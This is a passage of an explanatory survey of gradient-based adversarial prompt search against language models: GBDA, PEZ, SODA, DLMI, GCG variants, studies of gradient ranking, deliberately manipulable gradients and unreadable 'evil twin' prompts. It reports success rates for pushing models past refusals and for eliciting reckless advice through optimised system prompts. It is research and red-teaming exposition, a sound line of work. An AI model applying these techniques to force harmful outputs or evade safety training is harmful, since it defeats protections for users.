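*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) described Gumbel Attack, an early attempt with text, and used it against classifiers of reviews, news and questions. The method trained a separate network to choose which words to replace and to produce a distribution over replacements. For word-based models, the replacements came from a list of 500 frequent words. Once trained, the network could alter new texts without a new search for each one.

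In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) instead optimised a new table for each text. Their method, gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), uses a matrix Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into the token probabilities for that position. For the 20-token box prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the matrix would have about a million entries.

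The search starts close to the original text. The original token in each row gets a value of 12 or 15 and every other token gets 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of about 76% or 98%. At each of 100 steps, GBDA draws ten noisy versions of the text with Gumbel-softmax, computes the loss for each, and adjusts Θ using the average gradient.

The loss has three terms:

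L(Θ) = average over samples of [adversarial loss + λ₁ × fluency loss + λ₂ × similarity loss]

The adversarial loss compares the classifier's raw score for the right label with its highest score for any wrong label. It is max(z(right) − z(best wrong) + κ, 0), where κ is 3, 5 or 10. The loss falls to zero once a wrong label leads by κ, and then only the other two terms affect the text. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. For the box prompt, a tester could replace z(best wrong) with the score for "red".

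The fluency loss is the sum of −log p(next token) under a language model that uses the same tokens as the classifier. To apply it to soft words, GBDA averages −log p over the table for each position. This keeps the text readable but does not ensure that the question stays the same.

For the similarity loss, a language model computes vectors for the tokens of the original and altered texts in context. GBDA matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text, then adds up the similarities, giving rare words more weight. The loss is 1 minus this total, and its weight, λ₂, is between 20 and 200, compared with 1 for λ₁. Neither term is a strict rule, so a large enough improvement in the adversarial loss can outweigh both.

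At the end, GBDA draws texts made of real words, not blends, from the table until one fools the classifier or it has drawn 100. This gives it many chances to find a text that still works after the rounding. If only one text in twenty fooled the classifier, 100 independent draws would still have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that did.

The method draws the word for each position independently, so it can combine words that don't belong together. Suppose one position is evenly split between "New" and "Los" and the next between "York" and "Angeles". A quarter of the samples will then contain "New Angeles" and another quarter "Los York". The fluency term discourages such distributions but can't make the choice of one word depend on the other.

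Guo and colleagues attacked versions of GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM on 1,000 texts per task. On four tasks of sorting articles or judging reviews, accuracy fell from 87.6–99.2% to 0.1–7.6%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 76.3–84.6% to 1.3–13.5%. A separate measure of similarity in meaning mostly stayed above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

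These success rates are high, but the final check was only whether the classifier's answer differed from the original label. In one example, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second originally said there was "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the model labelled the pair a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the label changed to "entailment". A reader may well agree that this edit removes the contradiction. If so, the new label is not clearly an error. Other successes are harder to dispute. For example, changing "loops of worry" to "loops of hell" also changed the model's label.

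Searching for a distribution is useful in practice because it supplies many altered texts to try on other models. Guo and colleagues optimised tables against GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 samples from each on a BERT news classifier. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with about 107 tries per text. BERT-Attack, the best earlier method they compared, reduced accuracy to 10.6% with about 213 tries, and it needed BERT's probabilities as well as its answers.

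GBDA can only replace tokens, since its matrix has a fixed number of rows. The tokens it picks may also change when the tokenizer processes the finished text. In the paper's example, "jui" and "cy" join to form "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely mattered. The reported accuracies already account for it.

GBDA did much worse when the target was a particular piece of text. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* used it to look for prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, would complete with the name of a given US senator. GBDA never succeeded more than 5% of the time. On GPT-2, AutoPrompt succeeded 58% of the time and ARCA 72%. For other outputs of three tokens, GBDA's success rate on GPT-2 was below 1%.

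A chosen name is a much narrower target than any wrong label, which probably explains part of the drop. The test also kept only the most probable word at each position, whereas Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 samples, so its results may understate what GBDA can do.

### PEZ

Another way to limit the damage from rounding is to round during the search as well as at the end. But a search that rounds after every small step keeps returning to the word it started from, as in the earlier example with "blue" and "red".

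In 2023, Wen, Jain and colleagues, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed a version that remembers the small steps. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector for each slot but never runs the model on it. Each step goes like this:

1. Find the real word whose embedding is nearest to the continuous vector.
2. Run the model with that word in the slot and compute the gradient there.
3. Use this gradient to move the continuous vector, and leave the word alone.

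In the example, "blue" is at (0.2, 0.9), "red" is at (0.8, 0.3), and the first step from "blue" reaches (0.26, 0.82). PEZ continues from there with the same gradient, since the word in the slot is still "blue". After five steps the vector reaches (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.36 from "red" and 0.5 from "blue", so the word changes to "red" and PEZ computes the next gradient at "red".

PEZ therefore takes every gradient at a real text, which avoids misleading blends like half "green" and half "pen". But it applies that gradient to a vector somewhere else, where the direction may be wrong. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, where keeping a continuous copy of each weight gives higher accuracy than rounding after every step. Jang and colleagues describe a similar compromise for Gumbel-softmax, in which the model runs on a single chosen word but the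 gradient comes from the blend.

Wen and colleagues mainly used PEZ to find text that matches a picture, so that an image generator given the text would produce something similar. PEZ worked with step sizes from 0.001 to 100. Two methods that round after every step did little better than random prompts when the steps were small, much as one would expect from the example with "blue" and "red". With well-chosen step sizes, they did almost as well as PEZ. On a set of web images, PEZ scored 0.697 for the similarity between the original and generated pictures, compared with 0.689 and 0.688 for the other two.

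PEZ was also used to find a prompt that helps GPT-2 judge whether film reviews are positive. Accuracy was 80.8% with no added prompt, 88.1% with the PEZ prompt, and 93.4% with vectors that didn't have to match any words. Restricting the prompt to real words therefore lost about five points of a possible gain of nearly thirteen. But the prompts made of words could also be used on other models, unlike the free vectors.

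### Recovering a hidden input

When the search has more information, soft words can do much better than the early results suggest. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct an input from the model's output using SODA, a method that uses soft words without Gumbel noise. At every step, SODA also takes the most probable word in each slot, runs the model on that real text, and stops if the output matches, so it can find a correct text before the table has settled on it.

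In the main test, the inputs were up to ten random tokens long, and the search had access to the probability that a small model gave to every possible next token. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, while PEZ recovered 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. SODA's recovery rate fell from 100% for inputs of one to three tokens to 13.6% for inputs of ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none of the ten-token inputs.

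Soft words alone don't explain SODA's advantage. When Skapars and colleagues removed its other features, the remaining search over soft words recovered 23.4%, slightly less than the 24.6% recovered by moving the embeddings freely, with no table of probabilities. Two of the features that made the difference were regular resets and a decay that shrinks every θ toward zero at each step. The decay moves the table back toward equal probabilities, which presumably keeps the search from settling on a word too early.

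Full output probabilities also give the search an unusual amount of information, because in practice only the right input reproduces them exactly. When the search had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, SODA's success rate fell to 3.6%, though it was still the best of the methods tested. A tester who wants the answer "red" has even less information but an easier job, because any prompt that produces "red" will do.

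### Inversion by end-to-end differentiation

In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (February 2026), Denamganaï and Subr returned to the harder problem of making a model write a chosen text. They counted a search as successful if the model produced that text, whatever prompt the search found. Like GBDA, their method, DLMI, uses a table of probabilities and Gumbel-softmax, but with two main changes.

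DLMI learns the temperature instead of keeping it fixed. Each slot has its own temperature, which the search adjusts along the gradient together with the word probabilities. DLMI can also give the model the correct earlier words of the target while scoring each next word, a technique called teacher forcing. Without it, the model has to continue from its own output, and an early mistake affects everything that follows. The paper also covers search without teacher forcing, where the model's output is fed back into it as soft words so that gradients can pass through the whole generated text. Teacher forcing let the search reach good prompts in fewer steps.

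The targets were 20 tokens long and ranged from likely to very unlikely text. To make them, Denamganaï and Subr had the model rank all possible next tokens at each position and chose one near a given rank. Rank 1 produces the text the model would write by default, and rank 21 produces text made entirely of tokens the model gives low probability. They used five ranks from 1 to 21, with five targets at each, and tested two open models, SmolLM2 with 135 million weights and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The score was the share of the target's tokens that the model reproduced in the right order when it always wrote its most probable next token.

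After 2,048 steps with ten-token prompts, the larger model completely reproduced 24 of the 25 listed targets, including all those at rank 21. The smaller model reproduced only two, both at rank 1, and its average score was 0.39. With 80-token prompts, the scores were perfect or nearly perfect, depending on the model. The prompts mostly didn't contain the answer, since fewer than 20% of their tokens overlapped with the target.

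GBDA did poorly in the same comparison, especially on unlikely targets, and Denamganaï and Subr attribute most of the difference to the learned temperatures. But the gradients they measured were both steadier and less biased with a fixed temperature of 100 than with a temperature of 1, although in theory a higher temperature should increase the bias. So it isn't entirely clear why learning the temperature helps so much. The study was also small, with 25 targets per model, and Denamganaï and Subr had themselves adapted GBDA to a task it wasn't designed for.

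Still, 24 out of 25 is a striking result for a method so close to GBDA, which had rarely managed even three tokens on GPT-2. It means that rounding doesn't always make a search over soft words fail, at least when the search can choose the whole prompt. But the prompts were extremely unnatural. For the larger model, their perplexity (e raised to the average of −log p(next token)) ranged from 1.7 million to 31 million, while guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give 100,000.

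Denamganaï and Subr also ran preliminary experiments in which they kept a school mathematics problem fixed and optimised only some extra tokens in the prompt to help the model solve it. Scores rose by 9% to 35% relative to their starting level, depending on the model. The box prompt could be set up similarly, with a table of probabilities for "green" and everything else fixed.

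## How far the gradient's ranking can be trusted

HotFlip, GCG and the soft-word searches all compute the gradient at one point and use it to choose among words whose embeddings lie elsewhere. If the model were linear, this first-order estimate would rank those words perfectly. In a real model, it can fail because a new word's embedding is far from the old one, because two changes work only when made together, or because the gradient is close to zero.

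### Where a straight line misleads

The estimate is least reliable for words far from the current one, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faster-GCG* that the error can be large enough to change the ranking. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *TAO-Attack* that the estimate does not separate how well a move lines up with the gradient from how long the move is, so a long enough move can rank first even if most of it is perpendicular to the gradient.

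The earlier example shows this if we add "lamp" to the candidates for replacing "green". As before, "green" is at (0, 1), the gradient is (2, −1), and all the figures are invented. A cosine of 1 means the move points exactly along the gradient.

| New word | Embedding | Estimate | Distance from "green" | Cosine with the gradient | Estimate minus 3 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | −1.0 |
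| white | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | −0.6 |
| pen | (2, 0) | 5 | 2.24 | 1.00 | −1.7 |
| lamp | (5, 5) | 6 | 6.40 | 0.42 | −13.2 |

"Lamp" gets the best estimate although its direction is poor. Xu and colleagues first keep only the words whose moves line up best with the gradient, then compare estimates among those. This would remove "lamp" but not "pen", which lies exactly along the gradient. Li and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the distance, as in the last column, which puts both colours ahead of "pen" and "lamp". The ranking is still imperfect, because "white" comes first even though "yellow" had the best true score in the earlier example.

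Distance isn't the problem when two words matter only together. Suppose the search may change both words in "green key". "Red key" adds nothing, because the box already holds a red pen, and "green mug" adds nothing either. But "red mug" might make a model confuse the mug with the cup and answer "red". Let a be how far the first word has moved from "green" to "red", and b how far the second has moved from "key" to "mug", each from 0 to 1. If the change in score is 3ab, the slopes are 3b for the first word and 3a for the second, and both are zero at the start:

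| Change | Estimated change in score | True change in score | p("red") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" to "red" | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "key" to "mug" | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| both | 0 | 3 | 0.80 |

Running the model on each swap separately doesn't help here, because the true scores are also zero. After either swap, the slope for the other becomes 3 and the search would find it, but the scores give no basis for choosing the first swap. Soft words help in this case because if each slot starts with a tenth of its weight on the new word, both slopes are 0.3, and the search can raise the two weights together.

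How flat the slopes are depends partly on the choice of score. HotFlip raises the loss −log p(correct answer). If "blue" and "red" are the only plausible answers and "blue" is correct, the slopes of this loss are proportional to 1 − p("blue"), so they almost vanish when p("blue") is close to 1. For example, if p("blue") is 0.9999 and a swap reduces the lead of "blue" over "red" by 10 in the model's raw scores z, p("blue") falls to 0.31 and the loss rises by 1.16, but the gradient's estimate of that rise is only 0.001. With log p("red") as the score, the estimate for the same swap is 10 and the true change is 8.8. GBDA also avoids the problem, because it compares the raw scores directly.

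Within a single prompt, this kind of flatness shrinks all the estimates by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. It does more harm when a search averages gradients over many prompts, because the prompts on which the model is most confident contribute very little to the average. Flat spots inside the model can also change the order. Its layers use softmax to compute weights that set how much each position draws on the others. When one of these weights is close to zero, a small change in the embedding hardly affects it, although a new word might raise it a lot.

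### Estimated and actual changes

Li and colleagues measured how well the gradient's ranking of tokens matched the true ranking. At ten points in a single-slot search, they took the 64 tokens with the best gradient values and ran the model on each to find the true ranking. The two rankings scored only 0.044 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Penalising distant tokens raised the score to 0.285.

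But those 64 tokens were already the top-ranked in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A ranking can separate good words from bad ones across the whole vocabulary even if it is useless for ordering the best few.

Cardoso and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their searches look for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such features, they revisited finished searches and tested new swaps at each step. When they drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient values, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks. The top ranks still held a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the occasional very good swap tended to be there. When they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, more of the helpful swaps came from the better-ranked ranges.

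Cardoso and colleagues also drew candidates from the model's own predictions of likely words, without using the gradient. Many of the helpful candidates were near the very bottom of the gradient's ranking, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. So a search that relies on the ranking may systematically miss a useful comma or line break.

Search results also vary a lot from run to run. For each feature, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt. The median gap between the best and worst results was a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable input exists.

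### Gradient-chosen words against random ones

If the ranking is this noisy, a search might do just as well with random candidates. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found that GCG did not do significantly better with its usual gradient-based candidates than with random single-token swaps. Both versions used the same starting text, number of steps and number of candidates per step, and both chose the best candidate by its true loss.

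The gradient may be more useful when good swaps are rare. If one swap in 100 helps, a random batch of 512 will contain at least one more than 99% of the time, and a shortlist adds little. If only one in 10,000 helps, the chance drops to 5%, and even a crude ranking is valuable. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models handle badly, describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to compensate for inaccurate estimates. It limits its own search to nearby tokens, where the estimates are more precise. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that with a vocabulary of two words, any shortlist of two or more includes both, so the ranking has no effect.

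Gradient-based methods did better in a broader comparison. *Claudini* (March 2026) gave 33 existing methods the same amount of computation to make five open models produce strings of ten random tokens. It removed features that some methods had for getting past refusals, so that only search quality mattered. It also counted a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass, which gave the gradient-free methods more attempts.

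GCG and its descendants reached the lowest losses among these methods. Two soft-word searches did about as well as GCG, but GBDA and PEZ were far behind. The four methods classed as gradient-free in the comparison had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, while GCG's was 4.4. These methods differ in much more than their use of gradients, so this is a less clean test than swapping only the source of the candidates. But it suggests that gradients help when the target is hard to reach and computation is limited.

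The two corrections for distance had mixed results. With its default settings, Xu and colleagues' method had an average loss of 3.3, lower than GCG's. After both methods were tuned automatically, GCG did slightly better. The 2024 version of Li and colleagues' method did much worse than GCG, so closer agreement between the rankings doesn't guarantee a better search.

An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, designed the methods that reached the lowest losses overall, mostly by recombining and tuning parts of existing ones. Its two best methods averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.5 for the best older method after tuning. At least one of the two was a soft-word search. Neither beat ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B, so the best method seems to depend on the model.

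### How exact the gradient has to be

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, from May 2026, tested how much worse a search performs when its gradient is a rough estimate. It predicted the gradient by applying a linear formula to the model's internal activity. To fit the formula for GCG, the study recorded true gradients during searches on 80 prompts and added variants with one token changed at random, for a total of 16,640 examples.

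The study then tried to get three open models past their refusals on 320 other prompts. The predicted gradient did about as well as the true one:

| Model | Success with the true gradient | Success with the predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

These differences are within the margin of error. Across all the token searches, the new version handled roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second.

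Using a predicted gradient instead of the true one lowered success more when the gradient determined the change directly. In another test, the study moved the embeddings one step along the gradient, without using real words. On Qwen3-4B, success fell from 12.6% with the true gradient to 6.8% with the predicted one, although prediction was so much faster that it still produced about six times as many successes per second. Errors also seemed to build up over repeated steps. With ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the true gradient succeeded 72.1% of the time and the predicted one 18.7%.

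The predictions were poor. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-3B, their cosine similarity to the true gradient was between 0.33 and 0.43, and they got the sign of each slope right only 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet in the same single-step check, they succeeded more often than the true gradient. A formula fitted on one set of prompts also did better on a second set than the formula fitted for that set, although it matched the true gradient less closely. Closeness to the true gradient is evidently a poor measure of how useful a direction is over a whole step.

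GCG can tolerate a rough gradient because it uses the true loss to make the final choice. The gradient only has to put enough useful tokens among the candidates, which in this study were the top 64 for each slot. But the study didn't run GCG with random candidates. Its random baseline was a single string of random tokens with no search, so it can't show how much of the success came from the gradient and how much from testing many candidates.

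Fitting the formula also takes time up front. In the single-step check, it took about 160 to 260 seconds, so the formula saved time overall only after about 1,280 to 2,110 prompts. A new model or a different kind of prompt may need a new formula. For a tester with one box prompt, computing the true gradient is simpler.

### Models with misleading gradients

The errors so far have been accidental, but someone who controls a model's weights can also make its gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this by adding a second, smaller network to a classifier. They trained the small network to give every answer about the same score, so that it hardly affected the classifier's decisions, but to have very large gradients at words they chose. Both are possible because a function's value can stay almost constant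 even where its slope is steep. For example, 0.001 × sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 10.

The combined model adds the two networks' outputs, so its decisions come almost entirely from the original classifier, while its gradients come mostly from the added network. Wang and colleagues tested this with BERT classifiers. The combined model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of film-review sentences and for 98% of sentence pairs when judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They also merged the two networks' weights layer by layer, which makes the added network harder to spot.

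They then used a version of HotFlip that changes the word with the largest gradient first, and counted how many changes it needed to alter the classifier's answer. When they had put the large gradients on the first word of each text, HotFlip usually wasted its first change there. One change was enough for 31.7% of the film-review sentences on the original model, while a similar share, 31.4%, needed two on the altered model.

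Putting the large gradients on stop-words impaired HotFlip more, because it tried to change all the stop-words before reaching the words that mattered. Wang and colleagues judged HotFlip "nearly useless" for analysing that model. In a stronger version, they also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. HotFlip then needed an average of 6.6 changes for film reviews and 5.5 for sentence pairs.

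The study used small classifiers and didn't test searches like GCG. A false signal about which position matters would probably affect GCG less, since it draws candidates from every position and checks their true loss. Large, misleading gradients could still fill each position's shortlist with poor words. Random candidates would be unaffected, because testing them requires only the model's outputs. If a gradient search finds nothing on a model from an outside supplier, a tester can run the same search with random candidates to see whether the gradient search missed any adversarial changes.

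## What search over the whole vocabulary returns

Even with perfect gradients, a search can return useless text, because the score it raises measures only the probability of the answer. For the box prompt, that score is log p("red"). The box, the cup and the question appear only in the starting text, and the score doesn't reward keeping them, so a search that may change every token can replace them.

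### Three ways to leave the task

Here are some places where a search might end up, with invented probabilities:

| Input | Right answer | p("red") |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | blue | 0.04 |
| "green key" becomes "red key" | blue | 0.55 |
| "the cup?" becomes "the pen?" | red | 0.97 |
| "What colour is the cup?" becomes "Just say the word red." | red | 0.98 |
| Everything becomes a string like "scarlet}} cup Wiki= paint (" | none | 0.99 |

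The tester wants the "red key" prompt, which still asks about a blue cup and gets a wrong answer. But this prompt has the lowest score of the four altered inputs.

Changing "the cup" to "the pen" makes "red" the right answer with a single swap, so even a very short search can find it. "Just say the word red" is an instruction to output the target, so a model that complies is only following instructions. An input can also supply the target without such an instruction, for instance by describing a red cup or repeating "red" many times. The unreadable string has no right answer, so nobody can mark "red" as an error.

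The problem gets worse as models get better. A model good at the task gives "red" a low probability on nearly every faithful input where the cup is blue, and a high probability when "red" is the right answer or the requested word. The highest-scoring inputs therefore tend to fall outside the task. A model that often confuses the cup with the pen would make more errors on faithful inputs, but a tester would rarely need gradient search to find them.

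There are also far more unreadable strings than readable ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If readable English allows about 20 plausible tokens at each position (a rough guess), only about 10²⁶ of those strings are readable, or one in 10⁶⁸. A search that starts from the box prompt and changes one or two tokens may still produce readable text, but one that runs for hundreds of steps and ignores readability almost certainly won't.

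### Why some string nearly always works

By the same numbers, a search for a short output should usually succeed. The model has 50,000 possible one-token answers, so each answer would come from about 2 × 10⁸⁹ of the 10⁹⁴ strings on average. Even if "red" came from only a billionth of that average, 2 × 10⁸⁰ strings would still produce it.

This argument doesn't prove that some string makes the model answer "red", because the strings may not be spread evenly across the possible answers. No string would work on a model that ignored its input and always answered "blue". We have to measure how much the input controls the answer.

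*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) kept a piece of Wikipedia text fixed and searched for a few extra tokens that would make the model continue it with a chosen token. With ten extra tokens or fewer, the word that came next in Wikipedia was reachable more than 97% of the time. The 75 tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability were reachable at least 85% of the time. Four extra tokens were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. So a search could probably still reach "red" if it kept the box prompt intact and added a few free slots.

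For longer outputs, Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many tokens one input position can dictate. Fort gave a model random text and added a freely chosen vector to the embedding at the first position. Gradient steps then adjusted the vector to make the model continue with a random string that Fort had fixed in advance. A Pythia model with 70 million weights produced strings of about 24 tokens half the time. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the figure was about 128. The length grew in proportion to the number of positions under control:

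t = κ × a

Here a is the number of positions, t is the length of output they can determine half the time, and κ is a constant for each model, such as 24 or 128.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. An embedding in the smaller model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so with perfect efficiency one embedding could determine about 520 tokens. The measured number was 24, so controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of input. For the five Pythia models in the study, this figure ranged from 15 to 25.

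Real words give much less control than free vectors, because each word choice provides only 16 bits of information. Fort replaced the first tokens of a 40-token random text in the smaller model, trying the whole vocabulary in each slot in turn. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one random output token half the time, and about 33 to force four. Overall, Fort estimates that forcing each output token takes about 8 input tokens.

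Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found a much higher limit for a newer model. They trained one vector for each text and put it at the start of the input to Llama-3.1-8B. With that vector, the model could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens right. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The model can predict much of an ordinary passage by itself, so the vector only has to supply the rest. The researchers found that the limit depends on how surprising the whole text is to the model, not on its length.

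This helps explain where the counting argument fails. Cherepanova and Zou's 20-token prompts often reproduced Wikipedia sentences exactly, but succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a string of random tokens. Denamganaï and Subr reached unlikely texts, but these were still far from random, since the model ranked their tokens around 21st or better.

"Red" is one token, and the model already gives it some probability after the box prompt. With 20 free slots, a search should nearly always find a string that produces it. Finding such a string is therefore weak evidence of a fault, since the same search would succeed on almost any model. For the same reason, requiring that no input ever produce the word is too strict a test for a model to pass.

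### What the unreadable prompts contain

The strings that searches return aren't completely random. In 2023, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that do the same job as readable ones. They took a readable instruction, had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to it, and ran GCG to find another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. Then they averaged this difference over the answers:

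log p(answer | original prompt) − log p(answer | new prompt)

The average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of answers.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess from the same answers was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. Across 100 instructions, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess and 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

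The soil prompt is garbled, but it still contains "aerate soil" and something like "ways", probably because the search had to match a hundred full answers about aerating soil instead of a single word. Many unrelated prompts can lead to "red", but it is hard to reproduce those answers with a prompt about something else.

*Evil twins are not that evil* examined such prompts token by token. Pythia-6.9B first continued passages from Wikipedia. A version of GCG then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, which averaged 8.4 tokens. The main analysis covered 208 of these prompts and found tokens with several different roles:

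- The last token matters most. Removing it almost always changed the continuation, and so did replacing it. It often leads naturally into the first word of the output, even when the rest of the prompt is unreadable.
- Some tokens do nothing. In 73.2% of the prompts, at least one token could go without changing the output. These prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. Nearly half of the removed tokens were digits, punctuation, bits of code and the like.
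- Fillers have to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do equally well.
- Keywords have only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the continuation described the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. But when a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the new output word was closer in meaning to the new keyword than to the old one in only 59% of cases.

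Natural prompts behaved similarly. More than 99.5% of the original Wikipedia passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, on average by 61% of their tokens. The last token again mattered most. So the reliance on a few tokens seems to be a general property of these models, and a search can exploit it. The models in this study were small, with at most 12 billion weights.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) describes experiments on 17 open models with ordinary tokens and on a small model trained on children's stories with one token per word, to avoid fragments of words. To measure a token's influence, they removed it and computed the divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. One story sentence, about a boy called Tom playing in the grass, had an unreadable counterpart that began with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw"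 and ended with "dancers" and a full stop. Removing the full stop from the unreadable version caused a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee" and 0.7 for "dancers". The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence.

Across the models, the most influential token was often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the most common type of token overall. For the two models whose prompts could be compared with the training text, the unreadable prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones. The study suggests that models may have learned less about rare tokens, which could give those tokens a stronger signal during the search.

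In Cherepanova and Zou's prompts, only about 2 of the 20 tokens on average came from the target sentence, and prompts with more of these tokens weren't significantly more successful. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens related to their source, such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets. A prompt for a sentence about an avenue in Minneapolis contained "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" among fragments of code and other languages. It was unreadable and also supplied part of the answer, so a prompt can drift from the task in more than one way at once.

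Cherepanova and Zou also compared these unreadable prompts with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. With Llama-2-7B and Wikipedia sentences, the average −log p per target token was 1.9 for the request and 0.60 for the unreadable prompts. A search guided only by this score would therefore move away from the readable request. With Vicuna-7B, the request had the lower score, at 0.09 compared with 0.26 for the unreadable prompts. They suggest that Vicuna's extensive training to be helpful may explain the difference.

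Most of these prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of the successful ones, and removing all the punctuation broke 97% of those for Llama-2. This is consistent with the finding that most prompts contain a token that can be removed, because *Evil twins are not that evil* searched for such a token, while Cherepanova and Zou picked tokens at random.

### Prompts that request or supply the answer

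In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026), Africa and Holmes reported a search that returned plain requests. They had trained three open models on examples of reckless advice about extreme sports or finance. Each example came with a specially made token, which they removed after training so that users couldn't type it. They aimed to tie the bad behaviour to this token so that it wouldn't appear in ordinary use.

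To test whether other text could bring the behaviour back, they ran GCG on a 20-token system prompt, the instruction that comes before a user's question. The score was the log probability of a reckless answer minus that of a safe answer to the same question. They ran the search on three versions of each model for both topics, which gave 18 prompts.

All 18 prompts asked for wrong or misleading advice, with fragments such as "misleading" and "Incorrect" among unreadable tokens. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed no sign that the prompts acted like the missing token. Africa and Holmes concluded that the search had found explicit requests for bad advice, which their handwritten prompts already made.

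On the trained version of Gemma, the most effective prompts led to believable dangerous advice in 71% of answers about sports and 53% of those about finance, compared with at most 5% and 11% on the original Gemma. So training had left the model able to give such advice when asked. These results don't show whether it also gives bad advice to people who ask for good advice.

When a search optimises a prompt over many questions at once, the prompt can also supply answers more subtly. Zhong and colleagues showed that AutoPrompt's fact prompts for BERT did this, despite the ban on answer words. Its prompt for the position a person held was "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT filled the blank with "bishop" for every person in the test. The prompt doesn't contain "bishop", but "consecrated" strongly hints at it. This hint raised the score because "bishop" was the most common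 answer in the training facts.

For six kinds of fact, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. As a result, they can understate BERT's factual knowledge as well as overstate it. Most of the training facts about continents had the answer "Antarctica", and with AutoPrompt's prompt BERT gave that answer for Snowdon, a mountain in Wales. With a handwritten prompt it answered "Wales", which is not a continent but does reflect some knowledge of the mountain.

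To estimate how much of the improvement was real, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if a basic classifier could predict it from the training facts, or if a BERT with scrambled weights or embeddings could learn to do so. They also tested their own method, which uses free vectors instead of words:

| Prompt | Accuracy on easy facts | Accuracy on hard facts |
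|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Free vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. The easy facts account for roughly four-fifths of AutoPrompt's improvement, even though there were more than twice as many hard facts. The free vectors gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so they probably helped BERT recall more. Zhong and colleagues caution that some of the hard facts may also be guessable in ways they didn't test.

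They also tried both methods on a BERT with random weights, which had therefore learned no facts. AutoPrompt produced no correct answers, but the free vectors still produced some. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this kind of research, concluded that it was still unclear whether optimised prompts do better because they add new knowledge to the model.

### What an unreadable string can still reveal

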